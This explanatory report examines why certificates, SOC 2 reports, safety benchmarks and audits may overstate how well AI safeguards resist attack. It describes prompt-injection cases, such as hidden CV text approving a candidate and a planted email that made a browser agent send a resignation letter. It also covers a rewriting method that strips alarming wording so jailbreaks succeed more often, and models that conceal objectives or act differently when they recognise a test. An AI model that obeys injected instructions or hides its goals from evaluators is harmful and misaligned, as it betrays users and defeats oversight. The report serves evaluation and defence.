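# Do certifications and benchmark scores give false assurance about weak AI safeguards?

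## What certificates, safety scores and audits examine

Companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) systems often cite outside evidence of safety and security. A certifying body may have checked the company against a published standard, an auditor may have given an opinion on its controls, or researchers may have scored its model on a set of harmful requests. Buyers and regulators rely on this evidence because few of them can examine an AI system themselves. They often want to know how well the system's safeguards work, meaning any measures intended to stop it from giving harmful help or taking unauthorised actions. Developers and governments both acknowledge that people can get past the safeguards now in use, so a system can have favourable results and weak safeguards even if everyone involved was honest.

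Suppose a recruitment agency wants a chatbot to answer candidates' questions and score their CVs. The vendor shows the agency a SOC 2 report (an accountant's report on the controls around a service), a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 (an international standard for managing AI within an organisation) and a test result showing that the underlying model refused 98 per cent of harmful requests. The agency's manager wants to know whether a candidate could manipulate the chatbot. The SOC 2 report most likely does not cover this. The certificate means the vendor has a process in which the question ought to come up. The refusal score is direct evidence, but only about the requests in the test, as the testers worded them.

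The agency is invented, but displays like this are common. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page lists a SOC 2 examination together with ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 27001, the corresponding standard for information security. The same row of badges includes one for a self-assessment under a cloud-security scheme. Salesforce presents its ISO/IEC 42001 certification to customers of Agentforce, its AI agent product, under the label "Trust Check".

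### Safeguards, jailbreaks and prompt injection

The agency's chatbot should not give out interview questions in advance. Safeguards could include training the model to decline, checking each reply with a filter, denying the chatbot access to the file that contains the questions, or monitoring accounts that keep asking for them. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block, such as a message that makes the chatbot reveal the questions. A universal jailbreak is a reusable one that works on most harmful requests in a domain. Researchers set different thresholds for "most."

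In prompt injection, the attacker instead hides instructions in material that the AI system reads, and the system follows them as if its user had given them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives an example. A job candidate with no access to a recruiter's software puts hidden text in a CV telling the software to approve the candidate for interview. The software, which should only have scored the CV, does so.

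The harm grows with what the system can do. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a demonstration with the agent in Atlas, a web browser in which the AI can click and type for the user. The testers planted in the user's inbox an email containing instructions. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the chief executive a resignation letter instead.

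### Certificates and SOC 2 reports

A certificate is a certifying body's statement that an organisation or product meets a named standard within a stated scope. ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 are standards for management systems, meaning the policies, roles, records and reviews an organisation uses to manage a particular matter. ISO/IEC 27001 covers information security. According to its abstract (IEC, 2023), ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for establishing, running and continually improving an AI management system within organisations.

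ISO, the other publisher, describes the AI standard as risk-based and process-oriented, and lists risk assessment and the protection of AI systems against threats among its core components. An auditor may well ask, then, how a company deals with jailbreaks. A good answer would be that the company has recognised the risk, made someone responsible for it, tests for it and reviews the results. But the standard does not set a maximum attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts, or of targeted requests, that get past a safeguard. Two companies could therefore run equally orderly processes and sell chatbots whose safeguards differ greatly in strength.

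Schellman, a certification body accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board, issued Anthropic's certificate. Anthropic (2025) called it independent validation that the company had "implemented a comprehensive framework to identify, assess and mitigate potential risks". It said the framework includes rigorous testing to verify that systems behave as intended. Anthropic was claiming to have a testing process, but a hurried reader could easily think the auditor had seen the models pass the tests.

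A certificate may also cover only some of a company's products. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* calls the standard's concept of an organisation quite flexible. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced its certification in 2024 for four named AI services, and a follow-up audit in November 2025 ended with no findings. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists eight enterprise products and three audit programmes: SOC 2 Type 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and the privacy standard ISO/IEC 27701. Six of the products fall within all three programmes, but ChatGPT Business and OpenAI Presence, a platform for customer-service agents, fall within only two each. A buyer who knows only that "OpenAI is certified" does not know which audits cover a particular product.

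SOC 2, by contrast, ends in an attestation report, which gives an auditor's opinion on an organisation's description of its controls. Certified public accountants do the work under the standards of their American professional body, the AICPA. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers their operation over a period, which according to PBMares' *SOC 2 Reports* is typically six to twelve months. *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022) lists the contents of a Type 2 report as the company's description of its system, management's assertion that the description is fair and that the controls worked, the auditor's opinion on those assertions, and the auditor's tests and their results.

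The company partly sets the standard it is audited against. The auditor asks whether the controls gave "reasonable assurance" that the company met its service commitments, judged by criteria for security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. According to the audit firm RSM Canada, only security is compulsory, and the company chooses whether to add any of the others. OpenAI's report for 1 January to 30 June 2025 covered every category except processing integrity. In principle, a vendor could commit itself to a stated level of resistance to jailbreaks, which the auditor could then test. Without such a commitment, an auditor can give a clean opinion on access rights, encryption and incident handling without testing how the chatbot responds to hostile messages.

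A SOC 2 badge also contains less information than the report behind it. The 2022 comparison describes SOC 2 reports as written for readers who already know the system, its risks and how the controls address them, and KPMG notes that the examination highlights any deviations from the intended controls. The agency's manager, looking at a logo on a website, sees neither that background nor any deviations.

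### Tests of models and reviews of safety practice

A model safety benchmark comes closer to answering her question. Testers give a model a set of prompts and count how often it refuses or answers safely. Most benchmarks are static tests, in which the attacks are fixed before anyone examines the system. In an adaptive test, the attacker changes approach in response to the safeguard. For its work on Atlas, for example, OpenAI trained an AI attacker that proposes a prompt injection, simulates how the agent would react, and revises the attack before committing to it. A 98 per cent refusal rate would be much harder to achieve against such an attacker than on a static test.

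Red-team exercises, in which people or programs attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses, typically use adaptive attacks. Here too, the buyer has to ask what the red team attacked. According to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* page, independent third parties carry out red-team assessments of the company's infrastructure. These assessments may be valuable for protecting customers' data, but they are separate from attempts to jailbreak the model.

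Audits of a developer's safety practices are the least settled of these signals. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which had advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, counts 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These frameworks set out how a developer plans to manage serious risks as its models grow more capable. Based on evidence published before December 2025, the report found that outside assessments of compliance remained limited, partly because no standardised external audits existed. "Audited" therefore has a much less definite meaning here than in accounting.

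| Signal | What it examines | Who examines it | What a pass means | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | The organisation's management of information security | A certification body | The organisation runs the required system within the stated scope | How the model responds to jailbreaks and prompt injection |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation's management of AI | A certification body | The organisation has working processes for finding and treating AI risks | Whether a given safeguard withstands an attacker |
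| SOC 2 Type 1 | The design of a service's controls on one date | A certified public accountant | The design suits the company's commitments and the chosen criteria | Whether the controls work in practice; the model's behaviour, unless a commitment covers it |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | The design and operation of those controls over a period | A certified public accountant | The controls also operated effectively during the period | Later changes; the model's behaviour, unless a commitment covers it |
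| Model safety benchmark | A model's responses to a set of prompts | The developer or outside researchers | The model refused or answered safely at the stated rate | Other attacks; the rest of the finished product |
| Red-team exercise | A model, product or infrastructure under attack | The developer's staff or outsiders | These attackers did not reach their goal with the time and access they had | Attackers with more time, other skills or other targets |
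| Audit of safety practices | A developer's conduct against its own framework or another yardstick | Outside reviewers | The developer kept to the yardstick, on the evidence the reviewers saw | Whether the yardstick is strict enough and the safeguards hold |

The table covers three different things: an organisation, a model and a deployed product. The organisation is the company, including its staff and procedures. The model is the trained network that turns text into more text. The deployed product is what the agency would use: the model plus filters, permissions, connections to other software and the agency's own files. A result for one does not carry over to another. A good filter can make a product safer than its model's benchmark score suggests, and access to email can make it more dangerous. SOC 2 comes closer to the product than an ISO certificate does because it looks at the system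 that delivers a service, but it assesses the controls around that system.

### When a favourable signal becomes false assurance

False assurance is more confidence in a safeguard than the evidence behind a certificate, score or audit warrants. Three conditions have to hold together:

1. There is a favourable signal, such as a certificate or a high score.
2. There is a weakness which lies outside what the examiners looked at, or which they looked for and missed.
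3. Somebody relies on the signal for that very matter.

The third condition is the easiest to forget. It isn't met if the manager uses the SOC 2 report to decide whether the vendor will keep candidates' addresses confidential, because the report covers that. She isn't mistaken to rely on it, even though the chatbot is vulnerable to hidden text in CVs. If she cancels a planned test with such CVs because the vendor "has SOC 2", all three conditions hold.

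A reader might reason that a company which keeps good records and reviews its risks probably takes more care over jailbreaks too. This inference is sensible and might justify a little more confidence, but it would not justify skipping jailbreak testing. False assurance is in this sense a matter of degree, and whether it exists depends as much on how the reader uses the signal as on the signal itself.

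A certificate that is honestly awarded and states its scope is not false assurance. AWS named the four services its certificate covered, so customers make no error in applying it to those services and their management. If they apply it more broadly, they may get false assurance even though the certifier did everything properly.

Fraud is a separate problem because the certificate, score or audit itself is false. AICPA states on its *System and Organization Controls* page that it is looking into anonymous allegations about the business practices of a compliance vendor, which it does not name. A later section examines the case of the compliance start-up Delve and the software project LiteLLM, which also involves allegations of misconduct. Better policing of auditors would help against invented evidence, but it would not help a buyer who reads a genuine certificate as proof of something the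 auditor never checked.

### In what sense the weakness is known

The second condition requires a residual weakness, meaning one that is known or reasonably suspected to remain after testing and repair. A vendor might object that its chatbot has no known weakness, and this is often right, since no one may yet know which message will get past it. But researchers have bypassed the safeguards of leading systems often enough that a buyer should expect some attack to work on the next one.

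Bengio and colleagues write that developers "still cannot fully prevent" their systems from performing even well-known and overtly harmful actions. They found that the success rate of attacks had been falling but remained relatively high. They also describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. Developers differ widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards, so a buyer who wants better evidence than a certificate may have trouble getting it.

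There is a technical reason to expect prompt injection to remain a weakness. David C compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into, say, a field on a web page and the database runs it. Programmers can eliminate that flaw with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database never treats the input as a command. A language model, however, receives the recruiter's instructions and the candidate's CV as one run of text and predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from all of it. Developers can train the model to give some passages priority or mark others as data, but the underlying technology does not separate instructions from data. He concludes that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated in the way SQL injection can be, and warns readers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" it.

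He is particularly wary of blocking known phrases, because an attacker can always reword an attack. Such a block would be a narrow fix, a change that stops a reported attack but leaves the flaw that made it possible.

OpenAI reached much the same view later that month. It wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and that the nature of the problem makes deterministic security guarantees challenging. The admission carries some weight because OpenAI sells the product in question, but the company also has a reason to present the problem as permanent, as it does by comparing it to online scams. Both statements are judgements by people who work on the defences, not proof that no remedy can exist.

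A buyer can still reduce the risk. David C recommends conventional safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do, whatever text it reads. If the agency's chatbot has no means of sending email, a hidden line in a CV cannot make it send one. He adds that a language model may be the wrong tool if the system cannot tolerate the remaining risk. The manager can act on that advice only if she knows that a risk remains, and neither the SOC 2 report nor the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is designed to measure it.

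## What a passed test can and cannot establish

Suppose the agency's manager asks for evidence about the chatbot itself. The vendor sends the chatbot 300 messages that try to extract the interview questions, and it refuses them all. She now knows more about the safeguard than she could learn from the SOC 2 report. But a poor safeguard can also pass this test, either by luck or because the messages were too easy, and she needs some idea of how likely that is.

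### The rule of three

Luck is the easier part to calculate. Let p be the failure rate, the chance that a message of this kind gets past the safeguard. If each trial is independent of the others, the chance that the chatbot refuses 300 messages in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 4.9 per cent when p is 1 per cent. A safeguard that lets through one message in a hundred would match the vendor's result about one time in twenty, and a weaker one would do so less often. Statisticians conventionally use one in twenty as the cut-off and say that the test gives a 95 per cent upper bound of about 1 per cent on the failure rate.

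The calculation works for any number of trials, n. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound on p is roughly 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) reminded surgeons of this rule when some were claiming series of keyhole operations without any deaths or complications.

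Some AI researchers already report their results this way. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which describes a protocol for evaluating AI systems, found no false positives among 20 components and gave 13.9 per cent as the upper limit on the false-positive rate. The result passed because the researchers had set a tolerance of 20 per cent in advance. They add that the result is no guarantee for kinds of component they did not include.

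The bound depends on the trials being independent, and often they aren't. Test writers tend to reword a few templates, and a chatbot that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a standard correction for this. With 25 messages per template and a correlation of only 0.1 between their results, the effective number of trials is about 29 per cent of the actual number. The vendor's 300 messages would then count as only about 88 independent trials, and the upper bound would rise to roughly 3.4 per cent.

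What the testers count also matters. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 document describing its model Claude 2. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 test prompts had drawn a response more harmful than a standard refusal. But it had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. Outsiders therefore cannot work out the share of responses that were harmful, which is the rate that matters most to users because they receive individual responses.

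### Repeated attempts and chosen inputs

An attacker can get past a safeguard with a 1 per cent failure rate by trying repeatedly. If the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. A candidate who wants the interview questions needs only one success, and with 300 attempts, as many as the vendor made, the probability of getting one is about 95 per cent. The vendor's clean result cannot rule out a safeguard that weak, because 1 per cent is at the upper bound it sets on the failure rate.

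When attempts have different chances of success, p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to explain how small tests miss failures that appear after release. A typical test set has hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use handle billions a day. A language model also picks its words partly at random, so a jailbreak it nearly always refuses may occasionally work.

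Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, found a way to learn more from a small test. They measured how likely each query was to produce the harmful output, rather than recording only whether it did. They then used the ten riskiest queries to estimate the risk of the worst query in a much larger set. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000 for dangerous chemical and biological information, their estimates were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86 per cent of the time. A developer could use such a forecast to fix a weakness before it shows up. But the method assumes that later queries come from the same source as the test queries, and the misuse experiments covered only attackers who do not adapt.

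Real attackers adapt, so the assumption that their attempts are independent fails. Suppose two chatbots each let through 1 per cent of test messages. One fails at random, whatever the message. The other always lets through the same 1 per cent of messages and always refuses the rest. Testers who draw messages at random and send each one once cannot tell the two apart. But an attacker who finds a message that works on the second chatbot can reuse it and succeed every time. Attackers can also learn from each refusal, so the hundredth attempt may be much more likely to succeed than the first.

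Dependence between attempts sometimes helps the defender. If someone sends the second chatbot the same refused message 100 times, it will refuse every time. The 63 per cent figure illustrates how small risks add up, but it could be too high or too low for a particular attacker.

More generally, Kaur states that a clean result on messages from one source puts no upper limit on the failure rate for another source, unless one assumes something about how the two are related. The attacker may concentrate on a kind of message that the testers hardly sampled. Sending another 3,000 messages of the kind already tested would tighten the bound for that kind, but the manager would learn nothing about the others.

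### How much a pass should change a buyer's mind

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends two questions about any report of zero harmful events: how many patients did the researchers study, and how thorough were they in looking for harm? The rule of three deals with the number. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, deals with the thoroughness:

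P(defective given a pass) = P(defective) × P(pass if defective) ÷ P(pass)

Suppose the manager thinks the safeguard is as likely to be defective as sound, and that 95 per cent of sound safeguards pass the test. If the test is lenient and 80 per cent of defective safeguards also pass, then out of 100 sound and 100 defective safeguards, 95 sound and 80 defective ones will pass. A safeguard that passes then has an 80/175, or about 46 per cent, chance of being defective, which is only slightly below her initial estimate of 50 per cent. If the test is demanding and only 10 per cent of defective safeguards pass, the probability falls to 10/105, or about 10 per cent.

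Both vendors could truthfully say that their safeguard passed. The manager would have to know how often defective safeguards pass each test to tell the two passes apart, and certificates and scores seldom include that information. The lenient test is more useful when a product fails it. Only 20 defective safeguards and 5 sound ones would fail, so a failure raises the probability of a defect to 80 per cent.

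The answer also depends on her initial estimate. Researchers have bypassed the safeguards of many leading systems, so she might reasonably start with a 90 per cent probability that this one is defective too. A pass on the demanding test would then lower that probability to about 49 per cent, and a pass on the lenient one would lower it to about 88 per cent.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show how much starting beliefs matter when testers have seen no failures. In one of their examples, 167 patients receive a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging and none has a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8 per cent. But doctors know that the old agent causes such reactions in about 0.15 per cent of patients. If they expect the new one to be broadly similar, the upper limit falls to 0.11 per cent. Good background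 knowledge made the rule look much too pessimistic here, but the background evidence on AI safeguards mostly suggests that the rule would be too optimistic.

Winkler and colleagues also warn that an upper bound can mislead people who use it in a further calculation. One of the researchers had a newborn daughter who was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The chance that she had the disorder was 1.8 per cent if they used the rule-of-three bound as the false-positive rate, and 5.3 per cent if they used their best estimate of that rate. The bound was meant to be cautious, but it understated her risk.

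### Which claims a clean result supports

Kaur applies the same reasoning to tests of AI models, calculating how far a clean result shifts the odds between two hypotheses. One is that the model's harm rate is too high, and the other is that it is acceptable, which Kaur mostly takes to mean half as high. Kaur calls the largest shift one result can produce within a given testing budget the test's "evidential ceiling".

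AdvBench, a well-known collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. On a test of that size, if the two rates are 1 per cent and 0.5 per cent, a clean result lowers the probability that the model is the worse one from 50 per cent to about 7 per cent. If the rates are 0.1 per cent and 0.05 per cent, the same result lowers it only to about 44 per cent, because harm is so rare that both models would often pass. The table shows how many independent trials, all clean, Kaur calculates that various claims require.

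| Claim | Harm rate of 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The odds shift twofold towards safety | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model with this harm rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds shift tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds shift a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

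The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 items. Sets of that size can support substantial claims about common harms but almost none about rare ones. If 100,000 trials is the most anyone can run, a clean result cannot shift the odds even twofold once the harm rate falls below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur does not claim to know which harms are that rare, but recommends that developers look for other kinds of evidence about any that are, instead of enlarging benchmarks.

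Kaur wrote partly to answer people who dismiss safety benchmarks as nearly worthless. By this reckoning, at a harm rate of 1 per cent, a clean result on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful output. But a model with that rate would produce about five harmful outputs in 520, so seeing only one also suggests a safer model. At harm rates below about 1.3 in 1,000, the single harmful output is the stronger evidence. A reproducible failure also shows that the model can produce the harmful output, a possibility that no number of clean results can rule out.

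The analysis also applies to adaptive attacks, but an expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the reply to the last, has carried out only one trial, because the messages aren't independent. That trial may still provide strong evidence. Suppose such a campaign succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold. A static test would need roughly 4,400 prompts to achieve the same reduction at a harm rate of 0.1 per cent. If the campaign would have succeeded against 90 per cent of both kinds, its failure is no evidence either way. The percentages are illustrative, but they show why judging a pass requires knowing how often a red team's attacks succeed against acceptable models as well as unsafe ones. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when attack success rates count as measurements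 of a system's safety.

Testers can find out how often their campaign catches an unsafe model by running it on one they already know to be unsafe, which Kaur calls a positive control. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but hardly ever report the results. Models that recognise a test may also behave differently in it, which would make a clean result weaker evidence of safety than these calculations suggest.

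The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur says, and the harm rates are assumptions based on sparse published estimates. The analysis also treats half of an unacceptable rate as acceptable, which is a problem for jailbreaks because, at a rate of 0.5 per cent, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 39 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A vendor might therefore meet Kaur's standard for a common harm with a safeguard that a determined candidate could beat.

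Buyers often can't do even the simplest of these calculations. In a preliminary review of nine documents in which developers described their models, Kaur found only one result reported with the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials.

### The audit gap and fragile assurance

More trials would help with the claims in Kaur's table, but *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that they would not help with some others. Laws and codes increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives or is not prone to escape human control. Testers who see only a model's outputs cannot provide that evidence, because a model that conceals an objective during testing produces the same test results as a model that has none. In the manager's terms, defective and sound models pass equally often, so a 50 per cent probability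 that a model is sound stays at 50 per cent however long the test.

Seth and Sankarapu call this mismatch the audit gap. They define it as the difference between the access to a model that an instrument's accepted evidence assumes and the access that independent verifiers can get. At the lowest of their five levels of access, verifiers can only query the model. At higher levels, they can read its documentation, examine some or all of its internal workings, or use the powers of a state.

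A safety claim is fragile if independent parties cannot reproducibly check it under comparable conditions, or if the evidence does not support the step from what the testers observed to what the developer asserts. A fragile claim may well be true, but it gives false assurance when someone relies on it more than the evidence allows.

To see how common the gap is, they reviewed 21 governance instruments, including laws, voluntary codes and developers' own safety frameworks. They rated each green if verifiers could routinely check its requirements, amber if verifiers could do so only partly or with special access, and red if verifiers would need access that nobody currently provides at scale. They rated 16 amber and three red. The red ones are a group of provisions in the EU's AI Act, California's SB-53 and an earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed. A United Nations resolution has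 no rating. Singapore's AI Verify, a testing toolkit with a questionnaire, was rated highest, between green and amber, because its claims are mostly ones that tests can support, such as performance on specified inputs.

The inventory is better as an illustration than as a measurement. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 instruments against the primary text and relied on secondary sources for the rest. Their discussion mentions four red ratings, but the inventory has three. They also depart from their own definition when they rate SB-53 red. They record that the law accepts behavioural tests and documentation, which outside evaluators can often obtain, so by that definition there should be little or no gap. They rate it red because such evidence cannot establish the claims the law is concerned with, which is a reasonable objection to the law but concerns the strength of the evidence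 more than access to it.

The argument applies less directly to jailbreaks, because resistance to them is not a hidden objective and anyone can see whether the chatbot has given away the interview questions. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for such narrow claims. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) draws a similar distinction and suggests that risks from human misuse may be easier to evaluate than risks from AI systems that act on their own in unintended ways. "The chatbot refused these 300 messages" is therefore a sound claim, provided the vendor lets others repeat the test. The broader claim that candidates cannot get the questions out of the chatbot is fragile, because the evidence covers only 300 of the messages that someone might write.

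Seth and Sankarapu's remedy is to give outside evaluators some evidence from inside the model. They cite research in which simple classifiers, trained on a model's internal activity, caught 95 to 99 per cent of its deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the honest ones. The researchers had more access to the model than current law gives independent verifiers. Seth and Sankarapu also concede that such evidence could be fragile in its own way, and they propose a voluntary pilot.

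### Whether bounded evidence is good enough

An engineer might reply that no test proves the absence of a fault. Regulators approve aircraft and medical devices on evidence that only limits the risk, and few people think they should stop. When a suspected side effect has not appeared in a drug's trials, regulatory requirements call for using the rule of three to set an upper limit on how common the effect could be, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

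Kaur would largely agree, and uses medicine as a model. After thalidomide and other disasters, regulators began to require clinical trials large enough to support the claims companies wanted to make, rather than deciding that trials were useless.

Seth and Sankarapu accept the reply for narrow claims and reject it for claims that a hidden property is absent. They argue that engineers understand fairly well how aircraft and medical devices fail, and that physics or chemistry limits the conditions in which these have to work. Frontier AI has no comparable limits yet. A simpler difference is that drug companies can test a sample of patients and expect later patients to be broadly similar, whereas a jailbreaker looks for whatever a safeguard's testers left out. The vendor may also change the model after the test, so evaluators have to decide how long a finding stays valid, which a later section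 discusses.

Another defence is that many regulators never meant to verify outcomes. They ask companies to document risks, run tests and report incidents because certainty is unattainable, and on this view part of the audit gap is deliberate. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge this but reply that the assurances in the legal texts go beyond what such processes can provide. They say they would substantially revise their position if, within two or three years, ordinary behavioural tests routinely caught hidden objectives before release. They would also do so if oversight bodies routinely accepted evidence of good process as sufficient proof that a catastrophic risk was absent. The second condition is odd because an oversight body can accept evidence that is too weak, which would itself be false assurance.

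The engineer is right that the manager can act without proof, provided she has a rough idea of how much the agency would lose from a mistake. Kaur's rule is to deploy if the odds of a defect are no higher than the loss from an unnecessary delay divided by the loss from deploying a defective system. If the agency would lose five times as much from a leaky chatbot as from a postponed launch, it should launch only if the probability of a defect is below about 17 per cent. If that probability was 50 per cent before testing, a pass on the demanding test lowers it to 10 per cent, which is low enough to launch, while a pass on the lenient test lowers it only to 46 per cent.

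She can also limit the harm from a jailbreak by keeping the real interview questions out of the chatbot's reach. A successful jailbreak might then do the agency no more harm than a delay would. In that case, even 46 per cent would be low enough, but she would have had little need for the test.

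## Whether safety benchmarks measure the strength of safeguards

The vendor told the recruitment agency that its model refused 98 per cent of harmful requests. That figure comes from a grader that marked each answer as safe or harmful, and the calculations in the previous section treated such marks as correct. But the test prompts may have been in the model's training data, or may be too blunt to resemble an attack. The test's settings can change the answers, and the grader can misjudge them. Most of these problems make a safeguard look stronger than it is, but some make it look weaker.

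### Scores that rise with general ability

An earlier worry was that many safety benchmarks did not measure safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) tested this by checking whether models with greater general capabilities also scored higher on these benchmarks.

They collected results on 12 benchmarks of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions, for 27 base models, which have only learned to predict text, and 26 chat models, which have had further training to follow instructions. They put each benchmark's results on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most. They called this combination the capabilities score, and it accounted for 70.8 per cent of the variation among chat models. Then they compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark.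 A correlation of 100 per cent means that the two rankings are identical, and a negative one means that more capable models tended to be less safe.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities score (chat models) |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
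| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| GCG | Resisting one kind of automated jailbreak | −28.4% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| TAP | Resisting another kind of automated jailbreak | −42.8% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

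For comparison, the ability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another. By that standard, ETHICS and TruthfulQA are largely tests of ability, as were about half of the safety benchmarks. A developer could raise a model's TruthfulQA score by training a larger model and present the increase as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. Sometimes the choice of formula alone causes the problem. Of two common measures of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, the Brier score had a correlation with accuracy of 95.5 per cent and the other 20.1 per cent. The Brier score includes a term that shrinks as the model gets more answers right, however well it judges its own confidence.

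On jailbreak tests, by contrast, more capable models did no better and perhaps slightly worse, though with so few models the weaker negative correlations could be due to chance. A good jailbreak score therefore doesn't just reflect a model's general capability. But Ren and colleagues warn that a low correlation with capability does not make a benchmark good, and a test that scored models at random would have a low correlation too. Later researchers have looked more closely at the tests' prompts and graders.

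### Prompts the safeguard may have seen before

Researchers publish benchmark prompts so that others can repeat the test, but developers can then train on them, deliberately or by accident. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) looked for signs of such training in ten guardrail models, which are separate models that screen messages for harmful requests. The test used 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. A guardrail scored a point for blocking a harmful prompt or allowing a harmless one.

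Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate guardrail on the public prompts, at 91.0 per cent, but ranked fifth on the new ones, at 33.8 per cent. Its drop of 57.2 percentage points was the largest in the study. Accuracy fell for all nine guardrails for which Young gives separate figures. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, 6.5 points, but was only 56.2 per cent accurate on the public prompts. It also answered about 11 per cent of the prompts like a chatbot instead of classifying them.

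Young suggests that the guardrails may have learned the public prompts, but acknowledges that the study can't prove it. The new prompts were also more subtle than most of the public ones, so a guardrail trained on neither set might still have done worse on the new ones. Young wrote the new prompts for the study, and there were only 145, so the margin of error is about 8 points.

The comparison is also skewed because about 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A guardrail that allowed everything would score about 38 per cent on the public set and 7 per cent on the new one without having memorised anything. Young also gives each guardrail's accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts, which makes a rough correction possible if one assumes that the guardrails allowed nearly all of the ten harmless new prompts. On harmful prompts alone, Qwen3Guard-8B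 falls from about 91 to about 30 per cent, so its drop is real. Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B, with a reported drop of 26.2 points, falls only from about 22 to about 19 per cent, so it caught few harmful prompts in either set.

### Prompts that announce their intent

AdvBench and HarmBench are two of the most widely used safety benchmarks. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) reports that both are full of phrases that few real attackers would use, such as asking how to do something "without getting caught". A model could learn to refuse these phrases without learning to recognise a harmful purpose.

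Golchin and Wetter, who work at the data-labelling company Labelbox, also found that many of the prompts are nearly the same. When they kept one prompt from each group of near-duplicates, AdvBench shrank from 520 prompts to 207. If a model failed on none of the prompts, this reduction would raise the rule-of-three upper bound on its failure rate from about 0.6 to about 1.4 per cent.

The main experiment used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to remove the alarming language from each request while keeping its purpose and details. Ten models, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-4o and a version of Claude Sonnet, received both the original and rewritten requests. A rewritten request counted as successful only if the answer was both harmful and usable in practice. The table gives the average attack success rate, here the share of requests that succeeded.

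| Prompt set | Prompts used | Original wording | Rewritten once | After further rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 207 | 3.86% | 87.54% | 96.47% |
| HarmBench | 200 | 10.55% | 79.10% | 91.60% |
| StrongREJECT | 288 | 3.54% | 88.06% | 97.95% |

The method was designed around AdvBench and HarmBench, so its result on StrongREJECT suggests that it exploits a more general weakness. The last column is closer to an adaptive test because GPT-5.1 could learn from its failed rewrites, but most of the increase came from the first rewrite.

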